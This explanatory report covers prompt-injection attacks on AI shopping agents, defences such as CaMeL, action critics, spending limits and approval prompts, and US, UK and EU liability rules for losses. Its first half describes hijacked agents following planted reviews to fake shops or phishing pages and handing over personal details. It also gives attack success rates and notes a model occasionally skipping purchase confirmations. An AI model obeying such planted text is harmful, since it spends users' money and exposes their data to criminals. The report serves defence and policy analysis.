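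The browser test is closest to online shopping, and its 0% attack success rate looks much better. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and auto mode withstood all 1,100. However, attempts in the same scenario are similar, so the estimate should rest on the 110 scenarios. With no failures in those, attacks might still be able to succeed in as many as 3% of situations. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to get past auto mode.

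Outside researchers' attacks have succeeded much more often against another Anthropic product. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed.

One safeguard can also weaken another. When Fable 5.1's filters against misuse for hacking or biology intervene, an older model that is less resistant to hijacking answers instead. In the browser test without safeguards, older models took over in about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. That works out to a success rate of about 12% after a switch and less than 1% otherwise. Ordinary shopping should rarely trigger the switch, though planted text that resembles hacking might.

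Screening takes time and sometimes flags legitimate pages. Chrome reduces the delay by checking for prompt injection while the main model is planning, according to daily.dev. False alarms are harder to avoid than delays, for the same reason as in email filtering. A filter may also miss malicious text that reads as naturally as the planted review in F-Secure's test.

### Separating planning from reading

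A more radical approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed the best-known design, CaMeL, in 2025. For the request to buy an electric kettle under $60 that arrives by Friday, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no web pages. It writes a short program: search for kettles, get each one's price, delivery date and rating, discard those that are too expensive or too late, then buy the one with the best rating.
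2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from a page, a separate reading model finds it and returns it in a fixed form, such as a number for the price. The reading model has no tools, so it can't open a website or pay anyone.
4. The software labels every piece of data with its source, and the label stays attached when the program copies the data or combines it with something else.
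5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against security rules. One rule might be that the delivery address must come from the user's account and never from a web page.
6. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

A planted review can't add a visit to a phishing page, because the planning model wrote the steps before the system read the review. This protection comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. That is a major advantage over training and screening, which a newly worded attack may get past.

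An agent protected by CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Louck and colleagues also put the loss at several percentage points. It could be larger for shopping on unfamiliar websites, where an agent often can't know the next step until it has seen the page. A shop might require an account, offer two delivery options or ask for a code, and a plan written in advance has to allow for all of these.

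CaMeL also can't tell whether the facts it collects are true. If a page falsely lists the $34 kettle as out of stock, the reading model will report that, and the program will follow its plan and buy the more expensive one. A fake shop with an invented five-star rating would also fit the plan. The source labels could help, for instance with a rule that stock information must come from the shop selling the product, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

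Other companies have borrowed parts of the idea. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it. Chrome uses a lighter version that mainly checks the agent's actions.

### Checking each action against the request

Chrome's "User Alignment Critic" is a separate model that checks whether each action fits what the user asked for. According to Google Cloud, it receives only metadata describing the proposed action and can veto that action. Because the critic never reads the page, planted text that has misled the main model can't reach it directly. Google based the design partly on CaMeL.

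Another proposed check, MELON, runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to do the same thing, the instruction probably came from the page. Task Shield uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's goals. Louck and colleagues write that MELON adds seconds of computing time, while Task Shield costs about $1 per 1,000 requests. That tenth of a cent per check is negligible for an ordinary retail purchase, but it would add about 14% to a payment of $0.007, the median for the payments between agents that Srivastava and Paul studied.

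These checks work best when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. For example, an agent shopping for a coat has no reason to email all its user's contacts. The checks work less well against a request that fits the task, such as the discount code in F-Secure's test. A good check should still flag an agent that is about to enter a Social Security number, provided the check has access to the details the agent is submitting.

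Checking only the finished purchase isn't enough. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark from Nanyang Technological University and its partners, tested four combinations of agent and model in 3,168 runs with planted attacks. It grouped the attacks by whether they would harm the user, a seller or the platform. The agents did not reliably prevent any of the harms the attackers intended. Attacks on users often succeeded while the agent completed its task normally, as in F-Secure's test, so the user would not notice a problem and checking the result would not reveal one.

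Attacks on sellers succeeded most often and disrupted the task the most. Nearly all successful attacks also harmed the platform, so a developer who measures only harm to its own users could miss much of the damage. The benchmark also shows why a low score on one company's test doesn't mean that agents in general are safe.

### Limits on sites and spending

Chrome restricts an agent to websites relevant to its task. A limit like this would have stopped F-Secure's agent from opening the phishing page. Gizmodo reported that the research firm Gartner has advised companies to go further and block AI browsers altogether.

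Restricting an agent to a short list of known shops would keep it away from most fake ones. But it could then no longer find good offers at shops the user doesn't know, which is one of the main reasons to have an agent. The list also wouldn't prevent hijacking through text that a stranger posts on an approved site, such as a review on a large marketplace.

Spending limits commonly cap each purchase or the agent's total spending over a week or a month. Their value is clearer when an agent encounters planted text many times.

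### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had used an attacking program that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It called 1% a meaningful risk, because an agent may face more than one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

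1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *p* = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

An attempt here means that an agent reads planted text, which won't happen in most purchases. A typical user's agent might take years to encounter 100 attempts, but a criminal whose page ranks first in a popular search could reach 100 agents in a day.

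However, published tests mostly contradict the assumption of independence. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the testers' results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Both are older models. None of the results include extra safeguards, except possibly those for Opus 4.5.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
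|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, using a browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

The formula overestimates the risk, especially after many attempts, because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. In Fable 5.1's browser test, all 29 successes came from 10 of the 110 scenarios, where attacks worked about three times in ten on average. Some scenarios may never fool a model, so someone whose agent keeps meeting the same failed trick is safer than the formula suggests.

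The same clustering is a problem for a company with millions of customers, because their agents share one model's weaknesses. Fraud could be rare for months and then hit thousands of people within days. The formula also doesn't account for attackers improving their text or developers fixing weaknesses.

The expected loss is easier to calculate because, without a limit on total spending, the attempts don't have to be independent. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts lead to one success on average. If each success costs the user $400, the expected loss from those 100 attempts is $400.

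| Limit | Expected loss from 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | $400 |
| $60 per purchase | $60 |
| $60 in total | $38 |

The last figure is $60 times the 63.4% chance that at least one attack succeeds, because the first success uses up the whole allowance. If successes cluster, that chance is lower, and so is the expected loss. But a total limit of $60 also stops the agent from making legitimate purchases once it has spent the money.

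Neither limit protects personal details or passwords, which may be worth more to a criminal than one purchase. Limits also do little against very small thefts. If a million agents each read a page demanding a $3 fee and 1% of them paid, the criminal would make $30,000 without exceeding anyone's limit.

### What the user needs to see before approving

Chrome asks for confirmation before an agent makes a payment, and ChatGPT Wallet does so for every purchase. This protects users only when the prompt appears. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 on asking for confirmation of financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk actions and 0.93 for others, according to Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*. If the score is the share of cases in which the model asked, it skipped about one financial confirmation in 50. Payment software that blocks any payment the user hasn't approved is safer, because it doesn't rely on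 the model to ask.

The prompt also has to contain the information that would expose the fraud. A picture of a kettle and a total are enough to catch a crude mistake, but the attacks described earlier need more:

| What went wrong | What the user would need to see |
|---|---|
| A hijacked browser changed the delivery address | The full address, marked as new |
| The agent chose a fake shop | The shop's web address, and whether the user has bought there before |
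| A false stock claim led to a dearer kettle | The cheaper kettle, and why the agent rejected it |
| The agent gave personal details to a phishing site | A separate prompt before it sent the details, since the payment looked normal |

Ordinary software should produce the prompt, as AP2 requires, using facts from the shop's signed cart and the user's account. The model has to supply the reason for rejecting a product, but the prompt can show which website that reason came from.

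Adding information to a purchase approval request doesn't help people who have stopped reading the requests. The best evidence on this comes from browser security warnings, which people have seen for much longer than approval requests from agents. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. They ignored no more than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, and the design and the type of danger both affect whether they do.

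Repetition weakens the effect. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment by Anderson and colleagues, visual processing of a security warning dropped sharply when people saw it for the second time. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better. Neither study involved shopping, where people may be more attentive because their own money is at stake. But a browser warning signals danger, while a purchase prompt nearly always shows something the user asked for, so someone who has correctly approved 200 baskets has little reason to examine the next one closely.

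Users would probably read prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them. An agent could buy routine goods from familiar shops within a monthly limit, and ask only about a new seller, a new address, a recurring charge or an unusual price. The user would also have to avoid exempting small payments, since that would let through purchases such as a $3 licence fee from an unknown website.

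## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

Spending limits and approval prompts reduce the losses from hijacked agents but don't eliminate them, so someone has to bear the rest. Suppose a user gives a purchasing agent their card, asks it for a kettle under $60 and goes out. The agent reads a planted review, follows it to a fake shop and pays $58 for a kettle that never arrives. A week later, the criminals behind the shop use the card number to buy a $400 phone from an honest retailer.

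The $400 payment is ordinary card fraud because neither the user nor the agent made it, and the bank has to refund all or nearly all of it if the user reports it promptly. The honest retailer often ends up bearing the loss, unless the bank had verified the buyer. The $58 loss is harder to assign because the user did want the agent to buy a kettle and gave it a card to do so.

### Whether the user authorised the $58

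An AI agent can't owe anyone money because nobody can hold it legally responsible under existing American law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes. Nearly every state has a law on electronic contracts under which software can make a binding purchase even if no person reviewed it. These laws treat the software as its user's tool, which suggests that when an agent buys from a fake shop, the user is the buyer.

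However, the user never chose that shop and would have refused to pay it. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge. Payment rules mostly deal with permission to spend, while the agent's mistake was one of judgment.

The answer probably depends on how much the user left to the agent:

| What the user did | Case that the user authorised the payment |
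|---|---|
| Approved the basket, with the fake shop's name on it | Strong: this resembles any other purchase from a fake shop |
| Set a $60 limit and left the choice to the agent | Fairly strong: the purchase was within the limit |
| Asked the agent only to compare kettles | Weak: the user never asked it to buy anything, though they had given it the card |

A bank often can't tell these situations apart. It may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate would help, but most card payments don't come with one.

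### American debit and credit cards

In the United States, a customer's rights depend on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from bank accounts. It limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days, with higher limits for later reports. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

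There is an exception when the customer gave the card to the person who made the payment. A parent who lends a card to a teenager generally has to pay for whatever the teenager buys, until the parent tells the bank to stop accepting the teenager's payments. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, warns that this exception could apply to agents, so that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

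The exception is hard to apply to software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Even so, a bank could argue that the user made the payment, using the agent as a tool, which would also leave the user with the loss. The user's best reply is that the criminal made the payment by taking control of the agent. Regulation E already protects customers when a thief obtains a card or login by fraud, and planting an instruction for the agent could count as a new way of doing that. This argument is stronger if the planted text told the agent where to pay than if it only made a false claim about the shop.

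Users who pay by credit card have an easier route, because Regulation Z lets them dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, in addition to limiting their losses from unauthorised use to $50. They have to write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. They don't need to prove that the agent lacked authority, because their complaint is that the goods never arrived. Regulation E has no equivalent right for debit cards.

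Card networks fill much of this gap through chargebacks, in which the customer's bank reclaims a payment from the shop's bank. When goods don't arrive, network rules allow chargebacks on both debit and credit cards, usually with a time limit of about 120 days. The shop's bank then tries to recover the money from the shop, and bears the loss if the shop has vanished.

| | Debit card | Credit card |
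|---|---|---|
| The criminals' $400 phone | Legal right to a refund, with limits that depend on how soon the user reports it | Legal right to a refund of all but $50 at most |
| The agent's $58 payment | Legal right only if the payment was unauthorised | Legal right because nothing arrived |
| Network rules | Usually refund both | Usually refund both |

The user will therefore probably get back the $58 lost to an ordinary fake shop, whatever the law on agents turns out to be. The user is worse off if the shop sends a cheap kettle to create a delivery record, or if the agent buys an overpriced one from a genuine shop. In the second case, the user received what the agent ordered and may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

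*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers they are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. Such terms can't remove rights under Regulation E, so they matter mainly where the regulation is unclear. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. That limits the possible loss, but a credit card with a low limit would do the same, and the customer would keep the legal right to dispute a missing delivery.

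### British refunds for people tricked into bank transfers

British law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. A customer can lose at most £35 when someone misuses a lost or stolen card, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove its case, and a record that someone used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough to show that the customer consented.

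For an authorised credit card purchase, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company jointly responsible with the shop if the shop breaks the contract or makes a false claim. It covers items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. The buyer of a £45 kettle would have to rely on a chargeback instead.

Britain does more than most countries to protect victims of bank transfer fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers transfers between British accounts but not card payments. Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim unless the customer is vulnerable, so someone who lost £45 might get nothing.

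This scheme assumes that a criminal deceived the customer, which leaves a gap when an agent makes the transfer. In that case the criminal deceived the software, and the customer may never have heard of the shop. A bank could argue that the customer had authorised the agent's payments, which would rule out a refund for unauthorised payment. It could also argue that nobody had tricked the customer, which would rule out reimbursement for a scam. Each argument is plausible alone, but together they would leave someone whose agent was hijacked with less protection than someone who was personally deceived by the same shop. A regulator could close the gap by treating a trick played on a customer's agent as a trick played on the customer.

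Banks can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. That is meant to be a high standard, but nobody knows whether giving an agent with known weaknesses access to a bank account would meet it.

### Consent under the EU's payment rules

Under the EU's current second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, although the customer normally bears up to €50 of the loss from a stolen card. PSD2 gives no general right to a refund to someone tricked into approving a payment.

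For most online payments, the bank has to check the customer's identity in two ways, such as by phone and fingerprint. It also has to link the approval to a particular amount and payee, so a criminal can't reuse it for a different payment. If the bank should have required this check but didn't, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

This check works well when the user is present, because the approval names the fake shop and the price. An agent that buys while its user is away cannot supply the user's fingerprint and may not know the payee in advance. The law exempts some small payments, payments to trusted payees, and payments that a shop starts under an earlier agreement, but lawmakers wrote these exemptions for things like subscriptions. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* makes the same point about Britain, which kept similar checks after leaving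 the EU.

Shoppers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether or not they consented to the payment. This right would resolve most cases in which an agent bought the wrong item from an honest shop, though the user might have to pay for return postage. It doesn't cover tickets for a concert on a fixed date, and a fake shop would ignore the cancellation.

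### What the maker of the agent owes

The rules above divide losses among customers, banks and shops. None gives the agent's maker a clear share, even though its software chose the shop.

| Party | What it owes in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| User | Has to report the problem in time, and bears the $58 if no refund rule or chargeback applies |
| User's bank | Refunds the $400 and handles the dispute over the $58 |
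| Fake shop | Owes everything, but has usually disappeared |
| Fake shop's bank | Bears the $58 after a successful chargeback if it can't recover the money |
| Card network | Runs the dispute process, and normally pays nothing itself |
| Agent's maker | Owes nothing automatically; the user has to show that it broke a contract, was negligent or violated consumer law |

A claim against the agent's developer would be difficult to win. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. The user would also have to show what a careful developer would have done, which isn't obvious when OpenAI and Google say that no defence against prompt injection is complete. A claim would be easier to win if the developer had advertised the agent as safe, or had skipped a simple check such as comparing the shop's web address with the real retailer's.

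Contracts can also limit what a customer recovers. OpenAI's 2025 terms for the US limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year. A $58 claim would have fallen under that limit, but few people would go to court or arbitration over that amount.

Companies have had little success blaming their own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada was also selling the ticket. The provider of an independent agent that buys from someone else's shop has a weaker connection to the sale, so the decision offers only limited help to a customer whose agent buys the wrong item.

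### What the banks want

The Consumer Bankers Association based its paper on a symposium it held in late 2025 with banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer groups. Besides the uncertainty over Regulation E, the association was concerned that agents might choose cheaper ways to pay that lack chargebacks, such as stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to a currency's value). It also pointed out that card networks' promise to refund all unauthorised payments is voluntary, and that customers will turn to their bank for compensation whoever caused the problem.

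The association concluded that new law was unlikely soon and might be unnecessary. It suggested private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. Loyd stresses in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* that the association's white paper does not call for immediate regulation. Private rules could work, as they have for card payments, but they would let the industry decide how much of the loss customers bear.

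In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary ASB issued a report called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, according to *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The report warns that unclear responsibility leaves consumers exposed and that merchants could face a surge in chargebacks. It sets out five principles: transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems.

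The banks said that customers fear losing money to scams and "are not sure whether they will be protected", according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They objected to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, as in the kettle case, or that steer users to payment methods with weaker protection. They want agents to disclose their involvement in a purchase. They also want a record of what the customer asked for and what authority the agent had, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). These proposals would make disputes easier to settle, but they leave open who should pay when the record shows that an agent misunderstood its user or fell for a trick.

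Banks also have money at stake. Bain, a consultancy, expects pressure on the profits of banks and card issuers if companies such as Google and Apple become the place where people shop. Banks earn fees on card payments, so a warning about other payment methods helps their business. The warning is still fair, because many cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed. The banks aren't opposed to agents as such, and ING has promoted its own trial purchase of concert tickets.

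### How merchants, developers and consumer groups respond

The Payments Association, a British industry group, surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers. It asked who should pay if an agent made a £2,000 purchase when its user had told it only to research options.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Depends on the circumstances and contracts | 24% |
| Several parties should share the loss | 21% |
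| The AI company | 18% |
| The payment company | 15% |
| The consumer | 13% |
| The merchant | 9% |

The respondents were merchants themselves and, as expected, chose merchants least often. With only 100 answers, most of the gaps between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. It is clearer that no option had a majority, and few respondents thought consumers should pay for a purchase they never requested. Among large retailers, 29% blamed the AI company, compared with 12% of other respondents.

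In the same survey, 41% said they were very confident they understood who is liable for agents' purchases. That confidence seems misplaced, because the association writes that British law has no settled answer to the £2,000 case. The confidence may come from companies' own policies, since 55% of those with a formal policy were very confident, compared with 14% of those without one.

An honest merchant can lose both the goods and the payment if a customer successfully disputes what an agent bought. IXOPAY, which sells payment software, argues that banks won't share the risk until a payment carries proof of the agent's identity and the user's intent, so losses fall on merchants. This is broadly how online card fraud already works.

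Technology companies have mostly responded by adding controls and records, such as AP2's mandates and ChatGPT Wallet's approval step, rather than offering to cover losses. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it left payment, delivery and returns to the merchant. These designs prevent some losses, but they also produce evidence that the user consented. If the agent chose badly, that evidence can help the other parties but not the user.

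Consumer groups have a simpler interest, since their members would otherwise bear the losses. The National Consumer Law Center has long argued that American law should protect people whom criminals trick into making a payment. A 2024 bill would have done this and divided the cost between banks, but Congress did not pass it. The centre attended the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, but the rules kept comments anonymous, so readers shouldn't take the paper as the centre's position. Ginny Fahs of Consumer Reports has focused on an earlier stage, when the agent chooses a product. *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* summarises her concern that advertising and a product's place on the page already distort that choice. A refund rule based on consent would not cover this harm, because the user still gets a real product.

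### American Express's guarantee

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible U.S. cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistake. The Payments Association calls it the first such commitment by a card network. In November, Kiplinger reported that American Express was still the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases.

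The guarantee covers only registered agents and depends on a record of what the user wanted. If someone asks for a red kettle and the agent buys a toaster, comparing the purchase with that record should settle the claim. The case of the fake shop is less clear. The agent bought the right product at an acceptable price but wrongly trusted the seller, so the user might have to make an ordinary non-delivery claim instead.

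American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues most of its American cards itself, whereas they would need thousands of banks to agree. The guarantee also gives people a reason to use its card and developers a reason to join its programme. It probably costs little while few agents make purchases. American Express would learn more about agents' real error rate than outsiders can, and could use this to exclude unreliable agents.

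### How the placing of losses affects prevention

A company has a financial reason to add a safeguard when

*s* × *F* > *c*

where *F* is the fraud that the safeguard would prevent, *s* is the share of that loss the company would otherwise bear, and *c* is the cost of the safeguard. If *s* is low, the company may reject a safeguard that would save everyone money overall.

Suppose an agent makes 10 million purchases a year, and one in 10,000 goes to a fake shop at an average loss of $200, for a total loss of $200,000. Checking each shop's web address costs one cent per purchase, or $100,000, and prevents 80% of the loss, or $160,000. The check prevents more loss than it costs, but paying for it saves the agent's maker money only if the maker bears more than 62.5% of the loss. If the maker and a bank split the loss equally, the check would save each of them $80,000, so neither would have enough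 reason to pay for it alone, though they could agree to share the cost.

Leaving the loss with users would work worse. The expected loss in this example is two cents per purchase. If a user spent 30 seconds checking each shop, the time would be worth about 29 cents at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. Users could reasonably decide not to check, and having to check would defeat much of the purpose of an agent.

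Chargebacks already give a fake shop's bank a good reason to screen the shop, because the bank decides whether the shop can accept cards and may lose money if it disappears. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the industry has invested heavily in verifying agents and much less in verifying sellers. Larger chargeback losses might change that, but they would give the agent's maker little reason to improve the agent, because the maker pays none of them.

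Card companies have shifted losses before to encourage prevention. In October 2015, American card networks began charging losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side, the shop or the card issuer, had not adopted chip technology. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip terminals had fallen 87% by March 2019. The chips stopped the fraud, but the change in liability gave shops a reason to buy the terminals. Criminals also moved to online fraud, where chips didn't help.

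If developers had to pay for every loss, they might limit agents to a few large retailers, which would shut out small honest ones, and users would have less reason to set a sensible budget. A workable compromise would be for the bank to refund users all but a small amount, then recover the money from the company that skipped a reasonable safeguard. That requires the industry to agree on which safeguards are reasonable, which it hasn't done.

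### The law in late 2026 and what may change

| | In force | Proposed or under review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulations E and Z, state laws on electronic contracts, and general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices | Questions in Congress about unauthorised payments by agents |
| United Kingdom | Refunds for unauthorised payments, section 75, reimbursement for bank-transfer scams, and general consumer law | Changes to identity checks and possible guidance on AI from financial regulators |
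| European Union | PSD2 and the 14-day right to cancel | A new Payment Services Regulation, which does not yet apply |

US federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments by January 2026, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. In June, Representative Bill Foster asked a banking group whether Congress should deal with agents that make unauthorised payments. The group answered that Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully, without proposing who should pay (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026).

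Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, said in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision. That makes businesses responsible for the agents they deploy, but doesn't settle how banks should treat a customer's agent. The Mills Review, a long-term study of AI in retail finance by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), came out in July, according to KPMG, but it doesn't change the law. The Treasury has listed agent payments and identity checks as areas of work, and The Payments Association expects FCA policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

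EU negotiators agreed on the new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would make banks refund customers when a criminal poses as their bank, and make online platforms repay banks for some scams if the platforms had been told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Neither change clearly covers an agent that finds a fake shop by itself. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the $58. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

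Private rules may arrive before any of these laws change. About two dozen companies, including Visa and Mastercard, have formed a group to standardise how agents get authority to pay (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). The two card networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Such rules could fill many of the gaps, but cardholders are not parties to them. A network can change its chargeback rules without asking cardholders, who generally can't enforce those rules in court.
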